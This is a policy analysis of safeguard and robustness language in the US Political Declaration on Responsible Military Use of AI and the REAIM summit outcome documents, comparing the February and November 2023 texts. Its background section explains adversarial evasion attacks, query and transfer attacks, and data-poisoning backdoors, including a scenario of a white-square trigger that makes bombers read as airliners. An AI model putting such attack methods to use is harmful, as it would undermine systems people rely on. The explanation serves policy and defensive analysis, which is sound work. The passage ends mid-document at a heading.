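# Robustness commitments in the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and the REAIM summits

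## Background: robustness, non-binding commitments and verification

The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy (the Declaration) is a non-binding statement of good practice for armed forces that develop or use artificial intelligence (AI). The United States launched it in 2023. That year the Netherlands and South Korea also began a series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), each of which has produced an outcome document on the same subject.

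Military AI covers more than weapons. In their commentary *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, Pentagon officials Steene and Jenks (2023) include intelligence analysis, tools that help commanders decide, and even payroll among "military AI capabilities". Talks on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human intervention, take place separately in Geneva, where a group of governmental experts has led the work since 2017 (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026, *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*).

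The four texts, in order of date:

- 16 February 2023: in The Hague, REAIM (2023) issued the Call to Action, at a summit that drew some 2,000 delegates by the count of the Government of the Netherlands (2023).
- 16 February 2023: at the same summit the United States unveiled the Declaration (the February text). A revised version followed in November 2023 (the November text), and 54 states had endorsed it by March 2024, according to Akin Gump's *State Department Hosts Inaugural Plenary Meeting on Responsible Military Use of AI* (2024).
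- 10 September 2024: in Seoul, REAIM (2024) issued the Blueprint for Action. South Korea's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Outcome of Responsible AI in Military Domain (REAIM) Summit 2024* (2024) puts the number of supporting states at 61.
- February 2026: in A Coruña, Spain, REAIM (2026) issued the Pathways to Action. Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) lists 45 endorsing states.

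All four documents contain some language on safeguards, testing or reliability. Its value depends on what kind of failure the safeguards must prevent, and on whether anyone outside a state could tell if that state's safeguards were missing.

### Failure by accident and failure by attack

A machine-learning system gets its behaviour from data rather than from rules written by a programmer. In the most common method, developers assemble many examples with the right answers attached, and an algorithm adjusts the numbers inside a model until its outputs match those answers. The finished model then processes new inputs, but training does not guarantee a sensible output when those inputs are very different from the training data.

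Many failures occur without an adversary. A model that learned to recognise armoured vehicles from summer photographs may miss them in snow, because snowy images are unlike its training data, or "out-of-distribution". People may have mislabelled the training images, or a design fault such as a badly mounted camera may give the model blurred images. These failures result from bad luck or poor work, and more careful work will usually reduce the risk.

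In an attack, unlike an accident, someone looks for the conditions under which the system fails and then produces them. Specialists treat the two as separate problems. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is the standard American reference on attacks. It covers those that exploit the statistical, data-based nature of machine learning and expressly excludes design and implementation flaws that cause failures with no adversary involved.

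Suppose a recognition system mislabels one image in a thousand during trials. In ordinary use under similar conditions, its owner can expect about the same error rate. But an opponent who knows what the mislabeled image looks like, and can reproduce it, may cause a mistake nearly every time. The trial error rate is an average over conditions the testers chose, so it may not hold under conditions an opponent chooses.

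Vassilev and colleagues use "robustness" to mean the ability to withstand attacks. For military systems, a broader definition is more useful: the ability to keep working as intended when inputs or surroundings change, including when an opponent changes them on purpose. A system that copes well with bad weather can still fail against a competent enemy. One of the better defences against attack is adversarial training, in which developers generate deceptive examples, label them correctly and add them to the training data. Vassilev and colleagues report that this usually lowers accuracy on clean data and is expensive to run. A defence ministry that wants resistance to attack therefore has to accept drawbacks like these, and a vague promise of "reliability" does not commit it to doing so.

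### Four kinds of attack

The first kind is the deceptive input, which the NIST taxonomy calls an evasion attack. It happens after training, when the system is in use. The attacker alters something that the system will observe so that the model gives a wrong output, often while a human looking at the same thing would notice nothing odd. For an image *x*, a model *f* and a false label *t* that the attacker wants, an early formulation of the problem was:

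minimise ‖δ‖₂ subject to *f*(*x* + δ) = *t*

Here δ is the change to the image, and ‖δ‖₂ measures its size (the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each pixel). The attacker wants the smallest change that still flips the label. With full access to the model, an attacker can calculate which pixels to alter and in which direction. Without it, an attacker can send trial images to the model and study the outputs, and Vassilev and colleagues note that recent techniques typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. An attacker can also train a substitute model, find a change that fools it, and use the same change against the real target. This last method looks the most useful in war, since an enemy can rarely run trial images through a working missile seeker.

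The changes can also be physical. Researchers have defeated a road-sign classifier by putting black and white stickers on the signs. In a military version, a crew would fix patterned panels to a missile launcher so that a reconnaissance drone's software labels it a civilian lorry. Some attackers make simple changes without calculating them. In one case described in the NIST taxonomy, researchers examined 4,600 web pages that a commercial phishing detector had marked as uncertain and found 100 adversarial examples. The attackers had mostly cropped, masked or blurred their images, much as armies have long used nets and paint to disguise equipment.

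Data poisoning happens earlier, when an attacker inserts or modifies examples before or during training so that the model learns false associations. In a backdoor attack, the model behaves normally until a particular pattern appears. For example, someone at a contractor that labels satellite photographs for an air force could add a few hundred pictures of bombers with a small white square on the wing, all labelled "airliner". The model would pass its acceptance trials, because no aircraft in the trials has a white square. Months later, the opponent could paint white squares on its bombers, and the model would classify them as airliners. Vassilev and colleagues observe that the trigger must be rare in normal operation for such an attack to succeed, which also makes it hard for testers to find by chance.

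Spoofing and jamming are electronic warfare techniques that predate machine learning. Neither has an entry in the NIST glossary, and the taxonomy leaves attacks on the platforms that carry AI systems to traditional cybersecurity. Both still matter for military AI. Spoofing means sending a sensor a counterfeit signal that it accepts as genuine. A drone that navigates by satellite, for instance, may receive false signals and compute a position forty kilometres from where it is, even if the model on board is working perfectly. Jamming means overwhelming a signal with noise so that the receiver cannot use it, as when an enemy transmitter cuts the radio link between a drone and its operator. The operator can then no longer intervene, and the drone must carry on, turn back or land according to the rule its designers gave it.

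### Safeguards, detectors and off switches

A safeguard is any technical or procedural means of preventing a failure or limiting its harm. Examples include a requirement that an officer confirm each target, a software limit that keeps a weapon inside a set area, and a rule against using a system in conditions where nobody has tested it.

Detection and deactivation are narrower concepts than robustness. A failure detector is a component or person that compares what a system is doing or receiving with what it should be, and raises an alarm when the two differ. A detector can miss a real failure or raise a false alarm, and tuning it to reduce one error tends to increase the other. A deactivation function switches off or disengages a system already in use, in response to either a human command or a rule stored on board.

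Steene and Jenks give an example that combines detection with deactivation in space-launch vehicles, whose AI-enabled monitoring and self-destruct systems react much faster than a human controller could. The example illustrates the engineering well, but it is a fairly easy case because the rocket's actual path can be compared with its planned one and nobody is trying to deceive the monitor. In a war, an enemy may jam the link that carries a human command to switch off, or fool the detector that an automatic rule relies on.

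### What a political commitment is

States often write down an understanding without creating a legal duty. Lawyers call the result a non-binding instrument or a political commitment. The US State Department's *Guidance on Non-Binding Documents* says that such a document may still carry "significant moral or political weight". The Congressional Research Service's *International Agreements (Part I)* likewise finds that non-binding instruments do not change existing legal requirements but may create moral and political incentives to comply, and are sometimes a first step toward binding agreements.

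Non-binding instruments are easy to endorse. In a submission to the International Law Commission, the UN body that studies and develops international law, the United States explained that the president can join one without the approval of Congress. The government must afterwards send Congress the text of any instrument likely to have a significant effect on foreign policy and, with some exceptions, publish it. The United States also warned that calling an instrument non-binding "establishes only what it is not". The label does not show how seriously a government takes the contents.

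The United States asked the Commission to stop using the phrase "non-legally binding international agreements", arguing that "agreement" should mean something with legal force. The project still had that title in June 2026, when *Non-Legally Binding International Agreements* (Fife, 2026) presented five provisional draft conclusions from the Commission's drafting committee.

A state that endorses a text of this kind publicly associates itself with the contents, and other governments, legislators and journalists can quote the text back to it. The state takes on no new legal obligation, so it breaks no treaty if it later ignores the text or withdraws its endorsement. Endorsement also leaves existing law unchanged. Steene and Jenks point out more than once, in discussing the Declaration, that the law of armed conflict binds a state whether or not it has endorsed anything about AI.

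No commitment in a non-binding text has legal force, so the verbs show how strong each one is. Treaty drafters use "shall", but drafters of non-binding texts avoid it, along with "agree" and "undertake", and choose among softer verbs.

| Verb | What the endorsing state puts its name to | Example | What would count as going back on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| will | its own future conduct | Endorsing states will "make public their commitment to this Declaration" (November text) | not doing it |
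| should | a standard of good conduct | "States should take proactive steps to minimize unintended bias" (November text) | falling below the standard, which on its own is not a promise |
| acknowledge, recognise | a belief or a concern | "We recognise the need to assess the risks" (Call to Action) | little short of a public denial |
| invite, encourage | a request, often to somebody else | "We invite states to develop national frameworks" (Call to Action) | nothing, since the invited party may decline |

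State Department lawyers generally recommend in the *Guidance on Non-Binding Documents* that drafters keep "will" out of non-binding texts, because readers may take it for a legal promise. But a standard handbook on treaty law, which the United States quoted to the Commission, lists "will" as the less mandatory word that most states use in place of "shall". This ambiguity has no legal consequence for the Declaration, since Steene and Jenks state explicitly that the Declaration adds no obligations. In the Declaration, "will" is the strongest word available for a political commitment, but it has no more legal force than "should".

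A commitment's strength can also depend on wording elsewhere in the document. Several items in REAIM's Blueprint begin "Commit to", but the sentence that introduces them is an invitation to "all stakeholders", including companies and universities. Strictly, the endorsing states are inviting everyone, including themselves, to commit. In the November text, wording elsewhere makes the measures stronger. The measures use "should", but the endorsing states declare in a separate passage that they "will" implement them.

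### What verification needs

Moral and political incentives work only if others can find out whether a state has kept its word. Verification means that someone outside the state establishes this from evidence.

Verification needs a standard definite enough to be broken. Lawyers have a similar test for agreements in general. The Congressional Research Service (2023) describes State Department rules that excluded arrangements lacking "precision and specificity" from the international agreements that the government had to report to Congress. A rule that an aircraft must return to base within sixty seconds of losing its link is definite enough, but a rule requiring "appropriate safeguards" is not until somebody settles what is appropriate. Verification also needs an observable object, event or document that differs according to whether the state has complied, and an outsider must be in a position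 to observe it.

A cap on missile launchers can satisfy all of these conditions. The limit is a number, and launchers are large objects that satellites or visiting inspectors can count. Software is much harder to verify. A drone whose recognition model went through two years of hostile testing looks exactly like one whose model went through none. Defence ministries and their contractors hold the evidence that would distinguish the two drones (test records, training data and the model itself), and they have good reasons to keep it from potential enemies.

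In the summit documents, "verification" usually has its engineering meaning, a check by the developer or owner that a system meets its specification. REAIM's Pathways uses the word this way in the phrase "testing, evaluation, validation and verification". REAIM's Blueprint uses the engineering sense in one paragraph and the arms-control sense in another, where states note that AI might help to monitor compliance with arms-control regimes but do not propose that outsiders verify the AI itself.

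Confidence-building measures are voluntary steps, such as exchanging policy documents, holding joint exercises or arranging visits, that reduce mistrust without proving compliance. For example, if a state shares its testing policy, other states can read the policy but cannot tell whether the state's engineers follow it.

### Three questions for each text

A government can meet a general duty to prevent malfunctions by testing a system on a quiet range in good weather. If the duty extends to deliberate interference by an opponent, the government also has to have someone attack the system during testing.

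A robustness commitment may require a system to have a specific property, or it may only call for attention to the subject. If it requires a drone to disengage when its sensors disagree, engineers can test whether the drone does so. A statement that reliability matters only expresses an opinion, which a government can hold sincerely while fielding an unreliable system.

An outsider could easily notice if a state ignored a commitment to publish a policy, because the policy would be missing. If the state ignored a commitment to fit a failure detector, an outsider would probably see nothing unusual until the system failed in public. Even that failure might not reveal the omission, because a failure with no detector can look the same from outside as one that a good detector missed.

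## February 2023: the Hague Call to Action and the first American text

The first REAIM summit took place in The Hague on 15 and 16 February 2023. Anyone could attend the roughly 25 panels, which covered subjects such as drone swarms, nuclear risk and harm to civilians. On the second day, representatives of 80 states, many of them ministers, met in private, according to Just Security's *Globalizing Responsible AI in the Military Domain by the REAIM Summit*. The organisers had not invited Russia, because of its invasion of Ukraine.

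Two documents appeared at the end of that second day. Wopke Hoekstra, the Dutch foreign minister, announced the Call to Action, which the supporting governments had agreed among themselves. Bonnie Jenkins, the American under secretary of state for arms control and international security, then presented the Declaration, a text from one government that other states could join later. She called it "the spirit of the summit coming to life", as quoted in Courthouse News' *Countries sign military AI pact at historic summit, but is it enough?*. Neither document refers to the other, and Just Security found the relationship between them unclear. The Declaration was to stay an American document while the United States collected comments from other states.

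### What the Call to Action contains

The Call has a short preamble and 25 numbered paragraphs, which it invites "governments, industry, knowledge institutions, international organisations and others" to support. In the preamble, the endorsing states note worldwide concern about "the potential unreliability of AI systems", alongside concerns about legal liability and escalation. They do not discuss what might make a system unreliable.

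In paragraph 3, the states recognise that they "do not and cannot fully comprehend and anticipate" what will follow from bringing AI into their armed forces. This would be a good argument for failure detectors and off switches, which exist largely to deal with unforeseen faults, but the states drew a milder conclusion. In paragraph 4 they see a need for better understanding, including "myth busting", and in paragraph 7 they recognise a need to assess the risks of different AI techniques in different military settings. They do not settle who should carry out the assessments or when, or whether a bad result should stop a system from entering service.

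Paragraph 8 comes closest to a statement on testing. It warns that a state that adopts AI too slowly may suffer "a military disadvantage", while a state that adopts it too early, "without sufficient research, testing and assurance", may cause "inadvertent harm". The mention of a military disadvantage implies an enemy, but only as a reason to adopt AI faster. The paragraph links insufficient testing to accidental harm, without implying an enemy. As a remedy, the states propose exchanging more lessons about reducing risk.

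The word "safeguards" occurs once, in paragraph 12, where the states "reiterate the importance of ensuring appropriate safeguards and human oversight". They add that people have limits "due to constraints in time and capacities". This could be a warning that an operator with only seconds to decide is a poor safeguard and that the system needs others, or it could equally be an excuse for weak oversight. Courthouse News read it the second way. The paragraph names no particular safeguard, so either reading is possible.

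Paragraph 10 also has some bearing on attack. It calls for "data protection and data quality governance mechanisms" from the early design phase, expressly including training data. A ministry that kept careful records of where its training images came from would have a better chance of noticing that someone had poisoned them. However, the paragraph is mainly about handling data lawfully and does not mention sabotage.

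None of the 25 paragraphs mentions interference by an opponent, a means of detecting failure, or a means of switching a system off. Paragraph 19 invites states to write national frameworks, strategies and principles on responsible military AI, but leaves each government to decide whether to cover these matters. The document's firmest commitments, neither of which requires a government to test its systems, are that states "will work to ensure" that humans remain responsible and accountable for decisions (paragraph 6) and that they are "committed to continuing the global dialogue" (paragraph 17).

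### Who endorsed it

Accounts of the summit differ on the number of endorsing states. Sterling (2023), in *U.S., China, other nations urge 'responsible' use of military AI*, reported for Reuters that more than 60 countries had signed. Corder (2023), in *US launches artificial intelligence military use initiative* for the Associated Press, and Courthouse News both put the number at 60, while Just Security put it at 57.

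The Government of the Netherlands (2023) published a country list with 57 entries, which is the best evidence because it gives names. One of the 57 is Palestine, which may be why the title refers to "countries and territories". The higher figures probably come from attendance. VOA's *Nations Discuss Military AI Use* (2023), compiled from news agencies, used "more than 60" for the countries involved in the meeting, and the caption to Sterling's photograph used the same phrase for the countries whose representatives posed after attending. The figure of 60 may also be 57 rounded up on the day.

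The United States, China, Britain and France endorsed the Call, so Russia was the only permanent member of the UN Security Council that did not. Germany, Japan, South Korea and Turkey also endorsed it. India, Brazil and South Africa attended but did not endorse. Israel also took part without signing, Sterling reported, and Ukraine did not attend. At least two of the governments that did not endorse, Brazil and Austria, wanted a treaty on autonomous weapons, but Chile endorsed the Call even though it had worked with Brazil and Mexico on proposals for binding rules.

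Getting the United States and China to endorse one text on military AI was a diplomatic achievement, although the text required very little of either. At the summit, China's representative, Tan Jian, urged countries to "oppose seeking absolute military advantage and hegemony through AI" and to work through the United Nations. Jenkins was meanwhile promoting an American framework. Both governments could support the Call because it did not address their disagreements. The Government of the Netherlands' *REAIM 2023 Endorsing Countries and Territories* (2023) describes endorsement modestly, stating that the listed countries "underline the need" to put responsible use of AI higher on the political agenda and to promote initiatives that help.

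### The safeguard paragraph in the February text

The American text was more specific. It consisted of twelve guidelines, each of which begins "States should", and the trade magazine Inside Unmanned Systems reprinted them in *State Department Issues Declaration on Military Use of AI and Autonomy*. The eleventh deals with safeguards. Under its first sentence, states should "design and engineer" their military AI so that it has two abilities:

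- to "detect and avoid unintended consequences";
- to "disengage or deactivate deployed systems that demonstrate unintended behavior".

A second sentence adds that states should implement "other appropriate safeguards to mitigate risks of serious failures". A third allows them to draw these from safeguards designed for military systems in general or for civilian AI.

Unlike anything in the Call, the first sentence describes properties that engineers can test for. It does not specify whether a person or the machine should decide to disengage, how fast that must happen, or what a drone should do once it has lost contact with the person who would give the order. Its scope also depends heavily on the word "unintended". A missile that an enemy has lured towards a decoy is doing something its owner did not intend, so a broad reading could cover deception. A narrower reading could limit "unintended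 consequences" to side effects and programming errors, which is how people ordinarily use the phrase.

The permission to borrow safeguards is just as open. A state could prepare for an enemy by drawing on armed forces' long experience of protecting radios against jamming and equipment against tampering. But because the verb is "may", a state could also satisfy the guideline by drawing only on civilian practice, which might not prepare it for an enemy.

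Under the tenth guideline, states should subject the "safety, security, and effectiveness" of military AI to "appropriate and rigorous testing and assurance" throughout its life, within its well-defined uses. For systems that keep learning after they enter service, states should also monitor them to check that "critical safety features have not been degraded". "Security" is the only word in the two guidelines that suggests hostile interference, and the text does not elaborate on it.

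### The Pentagon's "governable" principle

Much of this language was three years old. In February 2020 the US Department of Defense adopted five ethical principles for its own use of AI: responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. They followed 15 months of consultation by the Defense Innovation Board, an advisory body then chaired by Eric Schmidt. Under the fifth principle, the department "will design and engineer AI capabilities to fulfill their intended functions", according to its *DOD Adopts Ethical Principles for Artificial Intelligence*. In wording that the February 2023 text repeats, the principle also requires the same two abilities: detecting and avoiding unintended consequences, and disengaging or deactivating systems that behave in unintended ways. Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who directed the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, said in PBS's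 *Pentagon adopts new ethical principles for using AI in war* that "there has to be a way to disengage or deactivate" such systems.

The final wording differed slightly from the board's. Shanahan told reporters that lawyers had made most of the changes to suit the department, according to Navy Times' *The Pentagon now has 5 principles for artificial intelligence* (2020). Three years later, the United States proposed this wording to every government in the world.

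The State Department made only slight changes to the 2020 wording. It replaced "The Department will" with "States should", which turned a statement about the Pentagon's own conduct into a standard for others. It moved the phrase about intended functions to a separate guideline on well-defined uses. It adapted the testing guideline from the "reliable" principle in the same way, adding "appropriate and rigorous" before "testing". The sentences on other safeguards and on self-learning systems have no counterpart in the 2020 principles.

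### What Directive 3000.09 has that the February text lacks

The Pentagon had a second, much more demanding document, Directive 3000.09, which is its standing policy on autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. The Department of Defense first issued it in 2012 and reissued it on 25 January 2023, three weeks before the summit, as *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023).

The directive requires testing to give sufficient confidence that a weapon will work "against adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures", meaning adversaries who watch what the weapon does and change tactics in response. The armed services must design any weapon that contains AI to be resilient "against adversarial attacks and spoofing". If they modify an approved autonomous weapon and expect substantially different countermeasures from those in the original approval, senior officials generally have to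 review it again.

The directive's glossary counts enemy action among the causes of "failure", listing cyber-attack, infiltration of the supply chain, jamming, spoofing and decoys alongside human error and coding mistakes. The Federation of American Scientists quoted nearly the same list from the 2012 edition. The February text also refers to "serious failures", but it defines only AI and autonomy. A Pentagon engineer who read the safeguard paragraph with the directive in mind would assume that jamming counted as a cause of failure, while an official in another country would have no particular reason to.

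| Subject | Directive 3000.09, January 2023 | February text |
|---|---|---|
| Switching off | Clear procedures for operators to deactivate functions; a weapon that cannot stay within its limits of time and area must end the engagement or ask its operator | Ability to disengage or deactivate systems that show unintended behaviour |
| Conditions of testing | Realistic conditions, "including possible adversary actions" | "Appropriate and rigorous" testing within well-defined uses |
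| Changes after entry into service | Further testing to ensure that critical safety features have not degraded | Monitoring of self-learning systems for the same purpose |
| Deception of the AI | Resilience against adversarial attacks and spoofing | No provision |
| Tampering and intrusion | Anti-tamper mechanisms and repeated cyber testing | "Security" as one object of testing |
| Senior officials | Approval before development and again before fielding, for most autonomous weapons | Oversight of all "high-consequence applications" |

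The State Department's drafters evidently knew the directive. Both documents contain the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" and refer to critical safety features that "have not been degraded". *Dueling Views on AI, Autonomous Weapons* (Klare, 2023) also describes the Declaration as drawing on the directive. The directive reproduces the five ethical principles in full and has detailed rules about countermeasures a few pages away from "governable", so within the Pentagon that principle could be general. The version offered to other states included the principle but not those rules.

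Scope may explain some of this. The directive applies only to weapons, and excludes unarmed platforms and cyber capabilities. The Declaration covers all military AI, as the State Department (2023) stressed in written answers to the news site Breaking Defense, and a rule about decoys would make little sense for software that schedules lorry repairs. But the drafters limited their guideline on senior officials to "high-consequence applications", including weapons, and they could have limited a sentence on enemy interference in the same way.

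The directive shows that the US government already had suitable wording about adversaries, cleared for public release, when it published its February 2023 text without any. It does not prove that American weapons resist attack. It is an internal rule and has exceptions. Weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles against incoming fire under an operator's supervision can skip the senior review, and the deputy secretary of defense may waive that review for other weapons in cases of urgent military need. The directive's definition of failure also states that reducing risk does not mean "never engaging targets".

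### The first criticisms

Critics responded within hours, and most of them wanted a treaty. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Plan for "Responsible Military Use of AI" Constructive but Inadequate* (2023) appeared on the day of the launch. In it Michael Klare, a senior fellow at the association, called the American principles "comprehensive and commendable" but not readily enforceable. He wrote that any state, including the United States, could endorse them, claim to follow them and then "violate them with impunity". He was right about the law, but "comprehensive" was too generous, at least on robustness, where the Pentagon's own directive went much further.

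Stop Killer Robots, a campaign backed by many non-governmental organisations, was harsher. Its *USA announces feeble Political Declaration* (2023) ranks the commitments among the weakest that any state had proposed in UN discussions. The campaign also objected that both documents came out at the closing ceremony, which left participants no chance to engage seriously with either. The Declaration prohibits no autonomous weapons, and the campaign accused the United States of retreating from its position in Geneva, where it and five allies had accepted that some must be prohibited.

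That last charge looks weaker in hindsight, because the Declaration had not replaced the Geneva position. In May 2023 the United States and six other states proposed draft articles in Geneva that did cover prohibited weapons, according to *The United States Unveils Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), an account published for the American Society of International Law. The campaign also overstated its complaint that the Declaration failed to express the need for reliability and traceability, since the guidelines cover testing and auditable methods. Its complaint about predictability was stronger, because none of the twelve guidelines mentions it.

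Other objections concerned vagueness. Human Rights Watch challenged the United States to define "appropriate" in "appropriate levels of human judgment". The text also uses the word to qualify testing and safeguards, so the challenge applies to them too. Jessica Dorsey, an international lawyer at Utrecht University, told Sterling that the summit statement let states develop military AI however they liked "as long as they can say it is 'responsible'", and asked where the enforcement mechanism was.

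Duke University's *The law and the U.S.' new declaration on military uses of AI* (2023), by contrast, warned the United States against letting its eagerness to lead draw it into restrictions that the law did not require, and urged it to keep opposing a treaty. The campaigners thought the February text was too soft and some American lawyers thought it might be too constraining, but neither group complained that the safeguard paragraph left out the enemy. They were arguing about whether rules should be binding and which weapons to ban, and a treaty that copied the paragraph word for word would have had the same gap.

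American officials responded by arguing for shared practice. Corder reported that Jenkins spoke of an obligation "to create strong norms of responsible behavior" that would allow for changes in how armed forces use AI, and said that the Declaration could be "a focal point for international cooperation". She invited every state to join. The State Department described the guidelines as best practices that built on what the Pentagon already did. This approach has some merit, since governments without a shared idea of adequate testing would struggle to write a treaty clause about it. But these statements did not present shared practice as a step toward binding rules, and in Geneva the United States was opposing a binding agreement.

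The approach also depended on other governments joining. In April, Depp (2023) argued in *Making Unilateral Norms for Military AI Multilateral* that the Declaration was a good start and that the United States now had to work with its allies to make it a reality. In August, a State Department official still described it as a future "launch pad for sustained dialogue among endorsing states". The United States had not yet announced any endorsing states when the American Society of International Law's account came out on 30 October 2023. The safeguard paragraph was reworded soon afterwards.

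## November 2023: how the safeguard language was rewritten

In a speech in London on 1 November 2023, Vice President Kamala Harris called on states to join the Declaration. By then, 31 states besides the United States had endorsed it, according to the White House's *Vice President Harris Announces New U.S. Initiatives* (2023). The wording had changed during the negotiations, mostly through "haggling over individual words", according to Depp's *The Next Step in Military AI Multilateralism* (2024). AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, dates the new version to 9 November in its entry *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy* (2023).

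The twelve guidelines of February became ten measures, lettered A to J. Kahn (2024), in *How the United States Can Set International Norms*, describes this as a consolidation with some additions, such as a warning about automation bias (the human tendency to trust a machine too readily). The negotiators dropped the reference to exports of military AI and the paragraph on human control of nuclear weapons, which many states feared would legitimise those weapons.

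Depp judged that every change apart from the deletion of the nuclear language was either an improvement or "exceedingly minor". He also thought the negotiators had abandoned the promise to keep discussing the subject, but they had moved it to the list of things that endorsing states "will" do. Neither Depp nor Kahn discussed the safeguard paragraph, although its wording changed more than that of most other paragraphs.

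### Who endorsed it

On 13 November the United States announced the start of the Declaration's implementation. The U.S. State Department's *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (2023) names 45 states besides the United States, so the total had risen from 32 to 46 in under two weeks. Vergun's *U.S. endorses responsible AI measures for global militaries* (2023) gave the total as 47 on 22 November, probably because one more state had joined. Kahn counted 49 in January 2024. Some totals differ by one because some writers include the United States and others do not. The White House's figure of 31 excludes it, while the headline of CNAS's *The US and 30 Other Nations Agree to Set Guardrails* (2023) counts it among the 31.

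Of the 46 states, 29 belonged to NATO at the time. Japan, South Korea, Australia and Singapore also endorsed the Declaration, as did four African states (Liberia, Libya, Malawi and Morocco). No Latin American state was on the 13 November list, though the Dominican Republic joined later. Austria, which had declined to endorse the Call to Action, endorsed the Declaration.

China, by contrast, had endorsed the Call in February but did not join the Declaration. In the same week as Harris's speech, it signed a declaration on AI risks at a British summit, but that document covered only commercial AI. Analysts cited in Wang's *US-led AI declaration on responsible military use sees 45 countries join* thought China was more interested in multilateral discussion than in limiting its military options. The Declaration would have limited those options only slightly, since it leaves a great deal to each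 state's judgement. China's representative had stated in The Hague that it preferred to work through the United Nations, and this preference probably mattered at least as much.

Russia, India, Pakistan and Israel were also missing, so the United States, Britain and France were the only states with nuclear weapons that had endorsed the declaration. Norway and Poland were the only NATO members absent. Ukraine had not endorsed it either. Russia, Ukraine and Israel were all fighting wars in which AI had a growing role, so the list lacked armed forces with some of the most recent experience of using it in combat.

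A state has reasons to make its weapons resist attack whatever its rivals have endorsed, but it also has an interest in its rivals' safeguards. Kahn warns that an adversary could easily misread an AI failure as a deliberate act, which could escalate a crisis by mistake. The United States would therefore benefit if Chinese drones had reliable failure detectors, but the Declaration gave it no assurance that they did.

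### The two texts compared

The February wording below comes from the reprint by Inside Unmanned Systems. The November wording comes from the official *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*.

| Subject | February text | November text |
|---|---|---|
| Basic duty | "Design and engineer" systems so that they have two abilities, and add "other appropriate safeguards" | "Implement appropriate safeguards", with the two abilities as examples |
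| Detecting failure | "Ability to detect and avoid unintended consequences" | The same words, after "such as" |
| Switching off | "Ability to disengage or deactivate" systems that show unintended behaviour | "Ability to respond, for example by disengaging or deactivating" such systems |
| Failures covered | "Serious failures" | "Failures" |
| Self-learning systems | A "monitoring process" to ensure that critical safety features have not degraded | States should ensure the same result "through processes such as monitoring" |
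| Defined uses and general testing | Well-defined uses; "appropriate and rigorous" testing | Unchanged |

Under the February text, a drone that could not detect its own errors fell below the standard, whatever other precautions its owner took. The owner can now argue, under the November text, that the other precautions are enough. Deactivation became even more optional than detection, because "such as" makes the ability to respond one possible safeguard among several, and "for example" makes switching off only one possible response.

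The change for self-learning systems is harder to classify because it gives states more choice of method but makes them responsible for the result. The February guideline called for a monitoring process, and a state could run that process badly and still claim to have followed the guideline. Under the November text, states should ensure that the safety features still work, and monitoring is only one of the processes they may use. For example, the owner of a drone that updates its recognition model after every flight could monitor the model in service, run a fixed set of tests before accepting each update, or block updates during a war. The last two methods may well be safer than monitoring because they can stop a bad update before it does harm.

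The negotiators also deleted the sentence that allowed states to borrow safeguards from other military systems or from civilian AI. The deletion changed little, since states can do this without permission.

### How measures H, I and J fit together

Three of the ten measures deal with whether a system works and what happens if it does not. Under measure H, military AI should have "explicit, well-defined uses" and be designed for them. Under measure I, states should ensure that the "safety, security, and effectiveness" of military AI are tested and assured within those uses and throughout its life. Measure J contains the safeguards against failure.

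Suppose a navy buys software that finds small boats in pictures taken by a patrol aircraft. Following measure H, it specifies in writing that the software is for prompting a human analyst to look at boats more than five metres long, in daylight and moderate seas. Following measure I, it tests the software under those conditions before putting it into service, and repeats the tests when the software or the cameras change. Because some errors will get past the tests, the navy might follow measure J by adding an alarm that sounds when the pictures look unlike those used in testing, and requiring the analyst to search by eye when it does.

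If the navy had defined the use only as "maritime surveillance", its testers would not have known which boats or what weather to include. If the software had then missed a dinghy at night, nobody could have said whether it had failed or been used for the wrong job. "Unintended behavior" in measure J depends on a clear statement of what the state intended, which measure H is meant to provide.

Steene and Jenks explain part of this in their commentary, which appeared on the day the State Department published its list of 46. They write that a vaguely defined use makes unintended functions and outcomes more likely, and that a well-defined use makes rigorous testing easier. They advise treating the elements of the Declaration as "mutually reinforcing". Their explanation is well informed because Steene, unlike Jenks, helped develop the Declaration, but it is not an official interpretation, and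 the other 45 governments never agreed to it.

Measure I calls for testing only "within" the uses that the state itself has defined. If the navy's definition covers only boats that make no effort to hide, its testers can follow measure I without ever disguising a boat, but if it includes smugglers who cover their boats with blue tarpaulins, the tests must include tarpaulins. How much hostile testing a system receives under the Declaration may therefore depend on a planning document written years before the tests.

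### Safeguards in proportion to the harm

According to Steene and Jenks, measure J applies to every military AI capability, including those unrelated to attacks. They also point out that a safeguard can operate during design or development as well as in combat. A rule forbidding engineers to train a model on data of unknown origin could therefore count as a safeguard, even though it adds no feature that an operator could switch on or off.

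They interpret "appropriate" as proportionate to the consequences of failure, calling for stringent safeguards where those consequences would be serious and allowing lighter ones where they would be merely undesirable. They apply the same idea to testing under measure I. This is sensible for a text that covers both missiles and payroll software. It also brings back, as a matter of degree, the distinction the negotiators removed by deleting "serious" before "failures".

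Proportion is harder to judge when an opponent can choose the moment of failure. An accidental error in software that plans fuel deliveries might send a few lorries to the wrong depot on an ordinary day, and a ministry that considered only such errors would reasonably choose light safeguards. But an enemy who could cause the same error at will would wait until the first day of an invasion and misdirect every lorry at once. To apply the test properly, a state has to estimate the consequences of both deliberate and accidental failures. Steene and Jenks do not mention this, and their comments on measures H, I and J do not refer to an adversary.

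Their one example of a safeguard is the AI-enabled monitoring and self-destruct system on a space-launch vehicle. It supports their claim about coverage, since a launch vehicle is not a weapon. It also fits the November wording better than the February wording, because destroying a rocket is a response but would not normally be described as "deactivating" it.

The example also fits measure J badly because the measure concerns failures in military AI, whereas here the AI is the safeguard against a failure of the rocket. The monitor could destroy a healthy rocket by mistaking it for one that is off course, so under measure J the monitor would need a safeguard of its own. Steene and Jenks do not say what that might be. A human confirmation step would sacrifice the speed that they present as the system's advantage.

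### Did the rewrite weaken the standard?

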